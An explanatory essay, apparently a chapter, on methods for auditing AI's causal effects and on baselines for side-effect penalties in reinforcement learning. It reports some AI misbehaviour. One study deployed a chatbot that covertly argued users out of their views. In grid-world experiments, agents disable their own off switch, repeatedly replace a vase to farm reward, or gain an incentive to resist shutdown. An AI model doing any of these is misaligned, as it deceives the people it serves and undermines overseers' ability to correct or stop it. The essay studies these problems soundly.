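In a holdout, the developer gives the alternative to a randomly chosen group and the AI to everyone else, and the auditor compares the average outcomes. Since randomisation rules out confounders, the main remaining assumption is that what one group receives doesn't affect the other group. To check the randomisation, the auditor can compare the groups' measurements from before the experiment and see whether more people dropped out of one group than the other.

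Like the experiment on gate settings, a holdout can be slow if outcomes are rare. If the town shut the gate on a random half of all days, it would need about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, to detect the 3.44-point effect by the same statistical standard, and would cause about 34 extra floods. Shutting the gate on only 5% of days would reduce the extra floods to about 21 but lengthen the experiment to 34 years. A platform with millions of users can avoid this problem even with a small holdout.

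Some developers will share logs but won't run a new experiment. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses causal inference to predict the effects of changes to the system that places ads on the Bing search engine. An auditor can make such a prediction by reweighting the log. Each recorded outcome is multiplied by the probability that the alternative would have taken the same action, divided by the probability that the AI would take it.

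To estimate how often it would flood if the gate were always shut, the auditor gives open-gate days a weight of zero. The AI shuts the gate on 10% of heavy-rain days, so each heavy-rain day with the gate shut gets a weight of 10. The 10,000-day log has 100 floods on those days and none on light-rain days with the gate shut, which gives 1,000 weighted floods, or a flood rate of 10%. The weights average one, as they should. But all of these floods come from just 200 heavy-rain days, so the estimate's standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 for keeping the gate shut for 10,000 days. The method also fails if the AI never takes an action that the alternative would take, or if the recorded probabilities leave out a confounder.

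Outsiders can also recruit their own participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each person on arrival to an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or to an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Three of their studies were about British policies and a fourth was about real donations to Save the Children. Comparing the persuasive AI with the neutral one measures the effect of the attempt to persuade, and comparing it with the human measures the effect of having an AI make that attempt instead of a person.

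In their experiment, people assigned to a human were also less likely to get a partner, because a human had to be free. If impatient people had left that group, the groups would no longer have been alike, despite random assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the failed matches didn't change the mix of people they analysed, and that neither these failures nor the longer wait altered the AI's advantage.

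These conversations were short and openly persuasive, unlike most use of chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a deployed system. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

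| Treatment | Shift in attitudes, standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were equal in size, chance would typically produce differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but is very unlikely to be as large as 0.36.

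The covert figure includes people who rarely or never raised the topic. That suits an estimate of what would happen if a company deployed such a chatbot, but it doesn't show how persuasive the arguments were to people who encountered them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their evidence is good, but only for one economic policy. A chatbot that slanted its answers on subjects people ask about every day could have a larger effect. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether chatbots in general change political views.

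An auditor's findings also depend on which outcomes they measure. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave about 4,000 Americans either information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI about inflation and their finances, both, or neither. The conversation left people's uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged, but it changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. An auditor who tested only what people knew would have missed this effect. The four groups also let an auditor compare the effect of the information with and without the AI.

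### Sending in simulated users

If a platform won't cooperate, an auditor can open accounts and run them with software. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in early 2023 to find out whether YouTube's recommendations or users' own choices led people to partisan videos (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

The researchers took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users and chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. The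 researchers repeated the procedure two or three times per history on average, because YouTube's recommendations vary by chance.

The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a regression that controlled for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation between videos on this scale is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003.

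In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The design assumes that YouTube treats a bot as it would treat the person. To make the work feasible, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they accept that a slower experiment might give different results. To test whether subscriptions mattered, they had some bots subscribe to the person's three most-watched channels, which barely changed the outcome. Their findings apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, and the experiment would need repeating for any later version.

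A harder problem is that the recorded history doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of the person's own preference, but YouTube was recommending videos to that person all along. The experiment measures what happens when somebody lets the recommender make every choice after watching 60 videos. The result is strong evidence against the idea that passively following YouTube's suggestions led people to extremes. But because a bot has no tastes to change, the experiment can't show whether years of recommendations had shaped people's tastes.

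### Comparing changes between groups

Sometimes an AI reaches one place or occupation before others, and the auditor has records from both before and after. Difference-in-differences compares the change in the group that got the AI with the change in a group that didn't:

$$(Y^{AI}_{after} - Y^{AI}_{before}) - (Y^{other}_{after} - Y^{other}_{before}).$$

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the AI the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The auditor can check whether the outcome changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. The auditor can also repeat the calculation with a false, earlier start date for the AI, which should give an effect near zero.

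Suppose the town kept its gate shut until it installed the AI, and heavy rain then became a quarter more common. Floods fell from 8% of days to 6.56%, while at a neighbouring dam without an AI they rose from 6% to 7.5%. The design gives

$$(6.56 - 8) - (7.5 - 6) = -2.94 \text{ points}.$$

The before-and-after fall of 1.44 points badly understates the true effect of −3.44 points. The estimate of −2.94 is much closer, but it is still wrong because the rain raised both flood rates by a quarter, which is 2 points at one dam and 1.5 at the other. Comparing ratios would give the right answer here, so the auditor needs a reason to expect either equal changes in points or equal changes in proportion.

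*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, applies this design to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measures each occupation's AI use from records of conversations with the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-use occupations declined by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners showed no significant effect.

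That pattern is a reason for caution. Pay for many low-wage service jobs rose unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so a return to normal could look like an effect of AI. The difference also shows only how high-use occupations did relative to the rest, so it would not show a fall in pay or hiring that AI caused equally in all occupations.

When no single comparison group is similar enough, an auditor can build one from several. The synthetic control method gives each unaffected unit a weight $w_j$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average matches the affected unit's past as closely as possible. The estimated effect at time $t$ is then

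$$Y_{AI,t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}.$$

In the next example, the average flood rate at two dams without an AI exactly matches the town's flood rate in each of the three years before the AI arrived.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's dam | 7% | 9% | 8% | 6.56% |
| Dam B | 4% | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Dam C | 10% | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| Half B, half C | 7% | 9% | 8% | 10% |

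The estimate is again −3.44 points. It assumes that the mixture would have continued to match the town without the AI, and that nothing else affected only one of the dams in year 4. With enough comparison dams, the auditor can pretend that each one in turn got the AI and build a synthetic control for it. If several show gaps as large as the town's, the town's gap is weak evidence of an effect. Two comparison dams are far too few for this check. Even with 19, the town's gap would be the largest of the 20 about one time in 20 by chance.

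### Extending an earlier trend

Many AI products reached nearly everyone at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The auditor can instead extend the trend from before the AI and compare it with what happened. This needs only published statistics, but it assumes that the old trend would have continued, so every other change since then gets counted as an effect of the AI. The auditor can test the method by fitting the trend to an earlier period, predicting later years that still came before the AI, and measuring the errors.

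In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and compared it with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are failing to hire white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

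The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If the assumed growth since 2019 were off by 100,000 jobs a year, the error would add up to nearly 700,000 jobs by late 2026, almost half of the gap. For comparison, the core white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

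Other causes could explain the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the institute's earlier summary, *1 big thing* (2026), adds that companies were streamlining their operations. Employment in the core sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employers could hardly have replaced many workers with it that quickly, so something else probably started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

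Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, suggests that a shrinking population could be another cause. This could explain why the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while unemployment fell to 4.0%. It would also make a trend projected from years of population growth too high. But a smaller population doesn't by itself explain why office jobs fell while other jobs grew.

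Better evidence comes from comparing industries. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the wider economy, that share hardly changed. This makes a cause that affected all industries equally less likely, but interest rates might still have affected industries with widespread AI use more than others.

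An auditor can also use a company's revenue to estimate how many jobs to expect. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, calculates that by the end of 2025 nine software companies employed about 185,000 (16%) fewer people than the past relationship between their revenue and staff implied. This method accounts for slow sales, but AI can change revenue too. If a company starts selling an AI product that earns a lot and needs few staff, the method will show a shortfall in jobs even if AI has replaced nobody.

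### When the comparison group is affected too

All these designs except trend extrapolation and simulated users compare people or places that have the AI with others that don't. If the AI also affects those without it, which economists call a spillover, the comparison can overstate or understate the AI's effect.

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs and a random half of them use an AI to write their applications. Sixty of the AI users get jobs and 40 of the others do, so the experiment shows a benefit of 20 percentage points. But because there are only 100 jobs, half of the applicants would be hired whether everyone used the AI or no one did.

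A navigation app can produce the opposite error. Suppose everyone's journey takes 40 minutes when nobody has the app. Once most drivers have it, their journeys take 30 minutes, and the few drivers without it take 32 because the main road is emptier. A holdout would show a saving of 2 minutes, although the app saved its users 10.

At a dam, one day's decision can affect the next day's results. If the town shuts the gate on a holdout day, the reservoir will be fuller the next morning, when the AI may be back in charge. Some floods caused by the shut gate would then count against the AI. The town can reduce the problem by randomising whole weeks and leaving the first days of each week out of the analysis.

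The auditor can randomise whole towns or job markets to account for spillovers between people. Giving the AI to different shares of people in different towns also lets the auditor test for spillovers, which exist if people without the AI do better or worse where more of their neighbours have it. Randomising groups instead of individuals makes the estimates less precise. In an experiment on 50 towns with 1,000 users each, even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of users in the same town makes the 50,000 users as informative as about 4,550 independent ones.

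### When a prediction changes what it predicts

*Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) notes that an online shop's prices alter demand for its goods, but its choice of warehouse doesn't. Predictions can also alter outcomes if people act on them. If an app forecasts a traffic jam at eight o'clock and many drivers leave earlier, the jam may never form. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the system's outputs change the population it predicts.

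A performative prediction can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose a lender's AI predicts that 15% of a group of borrowers will default, and the lender charges them high interest. At that rate 15% do default, although only 10% would have at the normal rate. The prediction was correct, and if the lender retrains the AI on the new data, it will predict 15% again. An auditor who tested only the AI's accuracy would find no problem. Offering a random sample of borrowers the normal rate would reveal the extra defaults.

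Performativity can also spoil a comparison group over time. If a rival lender copies the high rates, borrowers who never dealt with the AI will default more often too. Similarly, the alternative chatbot in a holdout may have been trained on text that the deployed chatbot helped produce.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a measure of how far a platform can steer people, called performative power. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the people who use the platform and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of changes it could make to its algorithm. For each person $u$, $z(u)$ is their data if the platform continues as it is, and $z_f(u)$ is their data if it makes change $f$. Performative power is the average distance between the two, for whichever change makes that average largest:

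$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

Like causal action influence, this measures what could happen. To assess a change the platform has already made, an auditor can restrict $\mathcal{F}$ to that change alone.

An auditor can often estimate a minimum for performative power from an experiment. Suppose 40 of every 100 users click on a shop when a search engine lists it first, and 25 do when an experiment moves it to second. If the distance is 1 when a person's decision to click changes and 0 when it doesn't, performative power is at least 0.15. It could be higher because some people may have switched in the other direction, and because another change to the results might have a larger effect.

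The auditor needs to choose the population, the possible changes and the distance, and then make at least one change at random. An outsider can do this without the platform's help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss an experiment that uses a browser extension, which can alter what volunteers see on a page. The volunteers may differ from other users, and an extension can rearrange results but can't retrain the system that produces them. Adding up individual effects is also valid only if people don't influence one another, so a short experiment on scattered volunteers could miss much of what would happen if the platform changed its results for everyone.

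A product's effect also depends on its competition. In the model of *Performative Power* (2022), a monopoly can have a great deal of power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person, but two firms with perfectly interchangeable services may have none. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite the shutdown of the right-wing social network Parler, after which its users found similar conspiratorial content elsewhere and their total consumption hardly changed. Removing one chatbot might likewise have little effect if people can move to another, even if chatbots together have changed a great deal. An auditor should therefore say whether the comparison is with a world without this product or a world without any product like it.

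## With what should a side-effect penalty compare the world?

A designer who wants an agent to avoid needless damage has to choose a comparison before the agent acts, whereas an auditor can choose one afterward. A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so researchers have tried subtracting a side-effect penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the world moves away from a baseline.

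Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an AI's objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures impact on the world and $\mu$ sets the weight of the impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two separate choices. At each step their agent receives

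$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ the baseline state, $d$ a measure of how far apart they are, and $\beta$ the weight. An agent under an absolute ban on irreversible actions could never break an egg for an omelette. With a moderate $\beta$, it breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, and walks round the vase because the detour costs little.

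This research mostly concerns small reinforcement learning agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked for harmful effects during evaluation, for example by replacing the agent's real tools with simulated ones.

### Measuring the size of a change

The simplest baseline is the starting state, and the simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back there. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

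$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the number of steps doesn't matter, only the chance of ever arriving. The **unreachability** measure is

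$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

This measure fails in a grid world called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either move. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

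**Relative reachability** instead asks, for every state $x$, how much harder it is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. This loss, which counts as zero if $x$ has become easier to reach, is

$$L(x) = \max\{0,\; R(s'_t;x) - R(s_t;x)\}.$$

The measure $d_{RR}$ is the average of $L(x)$ over all the states in the world.

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two vases that can break but not be mended, which gives four states. The table extends their example to both vases, with $\gamma_r = 1$ and two intact vases as the baseline.

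| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 of 4 | 1 | 3/4 |

Krakovna and colleagues object to unreachability because it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their own measure only partly fixes this. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the measure is $1 - 2^{-k}$ for $k$ broken vases, and its value for a hundred is less than twice its value for one. If an agent's task required it to break ten vases, breaking an eleventh would add less than $0.0005\beta$ to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could solve this. For example, if only the states with a single surviving vase counted, the penalty would be proportional to the number broken, but whoever chose the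 weights would have to know that vases were what mattered.

A related measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces the reachability of states with the agent's ability to earn a range of other rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this measure.

### When the baseline is the starting state

In Sushi, another of the grid worlds, the agent has to cross a restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it when it arrives. Stepping onto the dish's square takes the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach its goal just as fast without doing so.

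If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized when the person eats the sushi, because states that contain the sushi can no longer be reached. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, and the person goes hungry. Krakovna and colleagues call this **interference**. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people or natural processes would have caused.

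Alex Turner described much the same problem as **clinginess** in *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*. Turner's agent had a list of permitted changes, such as those it had seen in examples, and was penalized for any other change to an object. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with reasonable levels of sensor noise, it broke nothing, while an ordinary learner broke over 80 vases. But the penalty applied no matter who caused the change. Turner calls an agent clingy when it stops both itself and other people from having certain effects.

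The easiest way for a clingy agent to avoid penalties might be to put objects, and possibly people, into some kind of protected stasis. Turner points out that patients cured of cancer will go on to break things, so the agent might cure them and then put them in stasis.

### Why sorting the variables is not enough

The agent in Sushi is penalised for something it didn't do, so an obvious remedy is to penalise only changes in things it can affect. Dietterich and colleagues had already shown how to separate exogenous from endogenous state variables, and a designer could apply the penalty only to the endogenous ones. The AI at the dam would then receive no penalty when it rained.

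The person in the restaurant would still go hungry. The agent can take the dish off the belt, so the dish's position is an endogenous state variable and the penalty would apply to it, even though the person's meal is part of the background dynamics because it would happen without the agent. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result, but it doesn't depend on the details of the restaurant.

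| Event | Can the agent affect the variable? | Would it have happened anyway? | Is it the agent's side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain falls on the dam | No | Yes | No |
| The person eats the sushi | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent takes the sushi off the belt | Yes | No | Yes |

Sorting the variables answers the question in the second column, but a penalty also needs an answer to the question in the third. An agent can have an effect by keeping something the same. After the agent takes the dish, the restaurant still contains uneaten sushi, as it did at the start, so a penalty that compares the world with its starting state counts the theft as a smaller change than the meal. To attribute the uneaten sushi to the agent, the penalty has to compare the outcome with a course of events in which the person eats.

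Sorting does make that course of events easier to construct, because a designer can copy the recorded rain into the baseline, just as the shop replayed its recorded demand. But the designer still needs a model of how the reservoir's water level would have changed with the gate in its default position. Sorting alone would be enough only in a world where endogenous variables change only when the agent changes them, such as an empty room.

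### Doing nothing from the start

The **inaction baseline**, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing from the start. In that world the person also eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to stop them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, made the idea of interference precise. They remove the reward for the task and leave only the term that discourages side effects. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ can expect from this term alone, and $\pi'$ the default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy has

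$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, an agent with no task should find nothing better to do than the default.

They tested this with a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which in a deterministic world creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. It never took the sushi with an inaction baseline, which caps the bonus at what an idle agent could have achieved. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. At least in these small worlds, the baseline removed nearly all the interference without weakening the protection against side effects, since agents in the other worlds caused the same number of side effects with it as without it.

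The inaction baseline creates a different problem, which the 2018 paper demonstrates in a world called Vase. A vase is travelling along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so a rescued vase is a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Suppose the agent would need four steps to reach the baseline state with its broken vase. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, unreachability is $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.04$, so if $\beta = 1$ the agent loses 0.04 points per step, far too little to deter it from earning 50. Once it has the points, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this **offsetting**. Choosing a smaller $\beta$ wouldn't prevent it, because after the rescue nothing in the reward favours an intact vase.

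In a discussion of the whitelisting proposal, a reader suggested an inaction baseline as a cure for clinginess, and Turner replied that the agent would still be penalised for people's reactions to it. Suppose a robot tidies a garage and uncovers an old bicycle, which the owner decides to sell. The owner wouldn't have sold it otherwise, so the robot is penalised for the sale and has a reason to prevent it. A designer could exempt people's reactions, but then an agent could escape the penalty by getting people to do the damage. Measures of reachability don't include the judgement about people's autonomy that would be needed to tell persuasion from manipulation.

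### Doing nothing for one step

The **stepwise inaction baseline**, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action but had taken all its earlier ones. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off the belt in the baseline too. The agent is therefore penalized for the rescue at most once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for similar reasons, since it doesn't penalize the same action repeatedly or penalize doing nothing.

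In its basic form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the moment of comparison. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on a moving belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent receives no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by using inaction rollouts. After each action, a simulator runs the world forward twice with the agent idle, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two futures. For relative reachability, they replace the reachability of each state $x$ with a weighted average over the rollout:

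$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)};\,x\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing more. Suppose the agent could have reached a certain state with an intact vase at any time, and can now reach it only until the vase breaks $n$ steps later. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the rollout value of that state falls from 1 to $1-\gamma^n$, a loss of $\gamma^n$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. A designer who worries about slow effects, like water seeping from the dam into a cellar, therefore needs a $\gamma$ very close to one. An earlier version by Turner and colleagues compares the rollouts at a single future step and misses anything that happens after it.

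Rollouts can also exaggerate an action's effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after take-off, so the penalty doesn't account for its plan to land. They recommend replacing inaction in the rollout with something else, such as the agent's own policy, which requires a good prediction of what the agent will do next.

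### How the combinations performed

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures using tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour each world was built to expose. A perfect simulator computed what would happen if the agent did nothing.

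| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | Unreachability | Similar to no penalty | High | 0 |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | 0 | High | Near 1 |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Near 1 | 0 if discounted, otherwise high | 0 |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Near 1 | 0 if discounted, otherwise high | Near 1 |
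| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Near 1 | High | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Near 1 | High | Near 1 |

An agent with no penalty did well in Sushi and Vase, so those two worlds test whether a penalty creates new problems. Only Box tests whether it prevents damage. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. So did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, because without discounting, a reversible rescue adds no penalty for the agent to offset.

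Unreachability with the starting-state baseline didn't cause interference in Sushi, but this was an accident. The belt never runs backwards, so the starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's choices. Victoria Krakovna acknowledged this in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and called it an artefact of the grid world.

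The failures in the table are better evidence than the successes. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true objective, which the agent couldn't see. A score of 0 means the penalty failed in that world at all eight values. A score near 1 means at least one value worked, but a designer who could measure the true objective well enough to find that value would hardly need a penalty.

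The formula for relative reachability penalizes only lost options. Krakovna and colleagues also tried penalizing gained options, which made offsetting worse. Under the inaction baseline, the agent then put the vase back even without discounting, because an intact vase offers more options than a broken one. But penalizing gains helped in a fourth world, where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability penalized only losses, but not when it also penalized gains.

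### Undoing what should be undone

The 2018 results favoured the stepwise baseline, but two years later Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it. In their example, an agent has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent gets the same penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the baseline is an open door and a broken vase, so it has no incentive to close the door. With the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a closed door and an intact vase, so closing the door reduces the agent's penalty for the rest of the episode.

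Closing the door is also offsetting, because the agent reverses an effect of its own action. Returning the vase to the belt defeats the purpose of the task, which was to keep the vase whole, but closing the door doesn't, because the agent opened it only to get to the shop. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, while the inaction baseline encourages both.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In Vase, the agent would earn points in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. The one-off reward was a poor design anyway. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of Vase, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more points, until she rearranged the world so that the agent couldn't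 catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. A further difficulty came up in the AXRP interview. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, the designer would have to reward all the good things that follow from people living longer, and Krakovna agreed that these are hard to specify.

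Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph instead. The agent would not undo anything caused by reaching its goal, but it could reverse its other effects. It may close the door, because reaching the shop doesn't cause the vase at home to break. It must not put the rescued vase back, because the rescue causes the vase to remain whole. This matches the intuition in both examples, but it requires a causal graph and a task with a definite goal. In the 2021 paper, they suggest it as a direction for research and do not test it.

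### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing is one of the available actions in a grid world, but for an agent driving a car on a winding road it leads to a crash, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Under the stepwise baseline, the car is always about to leave the road, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on seats that the crash would have ruined anyway. Lindner and colleagues note that the inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Following the road would be a better default, but it works only for driving, and a general penalty was meant to avoid the need for separate rules for each task.

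The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. The second view is more convincing for an agent that has just entered a restaurant, but much less convincing for a driver, since an agent that holds the wheel and does nothing has caused the crash. It is also less convincing at the dam. If the default is a permanently shut gate, the town floods on half of all heavy-rain days in the baseline, and the AI would receive no penalty for flooding it on those days too. Where an agent has taken over a job, the natural default is whoever or whatever would otherwise be doing it.

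Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the AI's start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty then compares the futures in which the signal arrived with those in which it didn't. With this baseline, the penalty counts even the effects of the AI's mere presence, such as the warmth of a robot's motor. But if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again, and the baseline would then include a running AI.

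Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also separate an absent agent from an idle one. Their model has an extra set of transition probabilities for a world without the agent, in which people carry on improving things for themselves. The expected value of that world, $V^\emptyset$, is the dividing line between helpful and harmful performance. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the line without being a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, $V^\perp$, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

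$$V \le V^\emptyset - \eta\,(V^\emptyset - V^\perp).$$

In the grid-world example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half. Unlike relative reachability, this scale counts only losses that matter to people. It is a tool for theoretical analysis, because computing it requires knowing the human preferences that a side-effect penalty is supposed to work without.

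Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that the longer an agent runs, the less the world in which it never acted resembles the present one, and so the less relevant that world is as a comparison. Resetting the baseline whenever the agent finishes part of its work would help, but she considered that ad hoc and said the choice of baseline was still an open question.

### When the world is random

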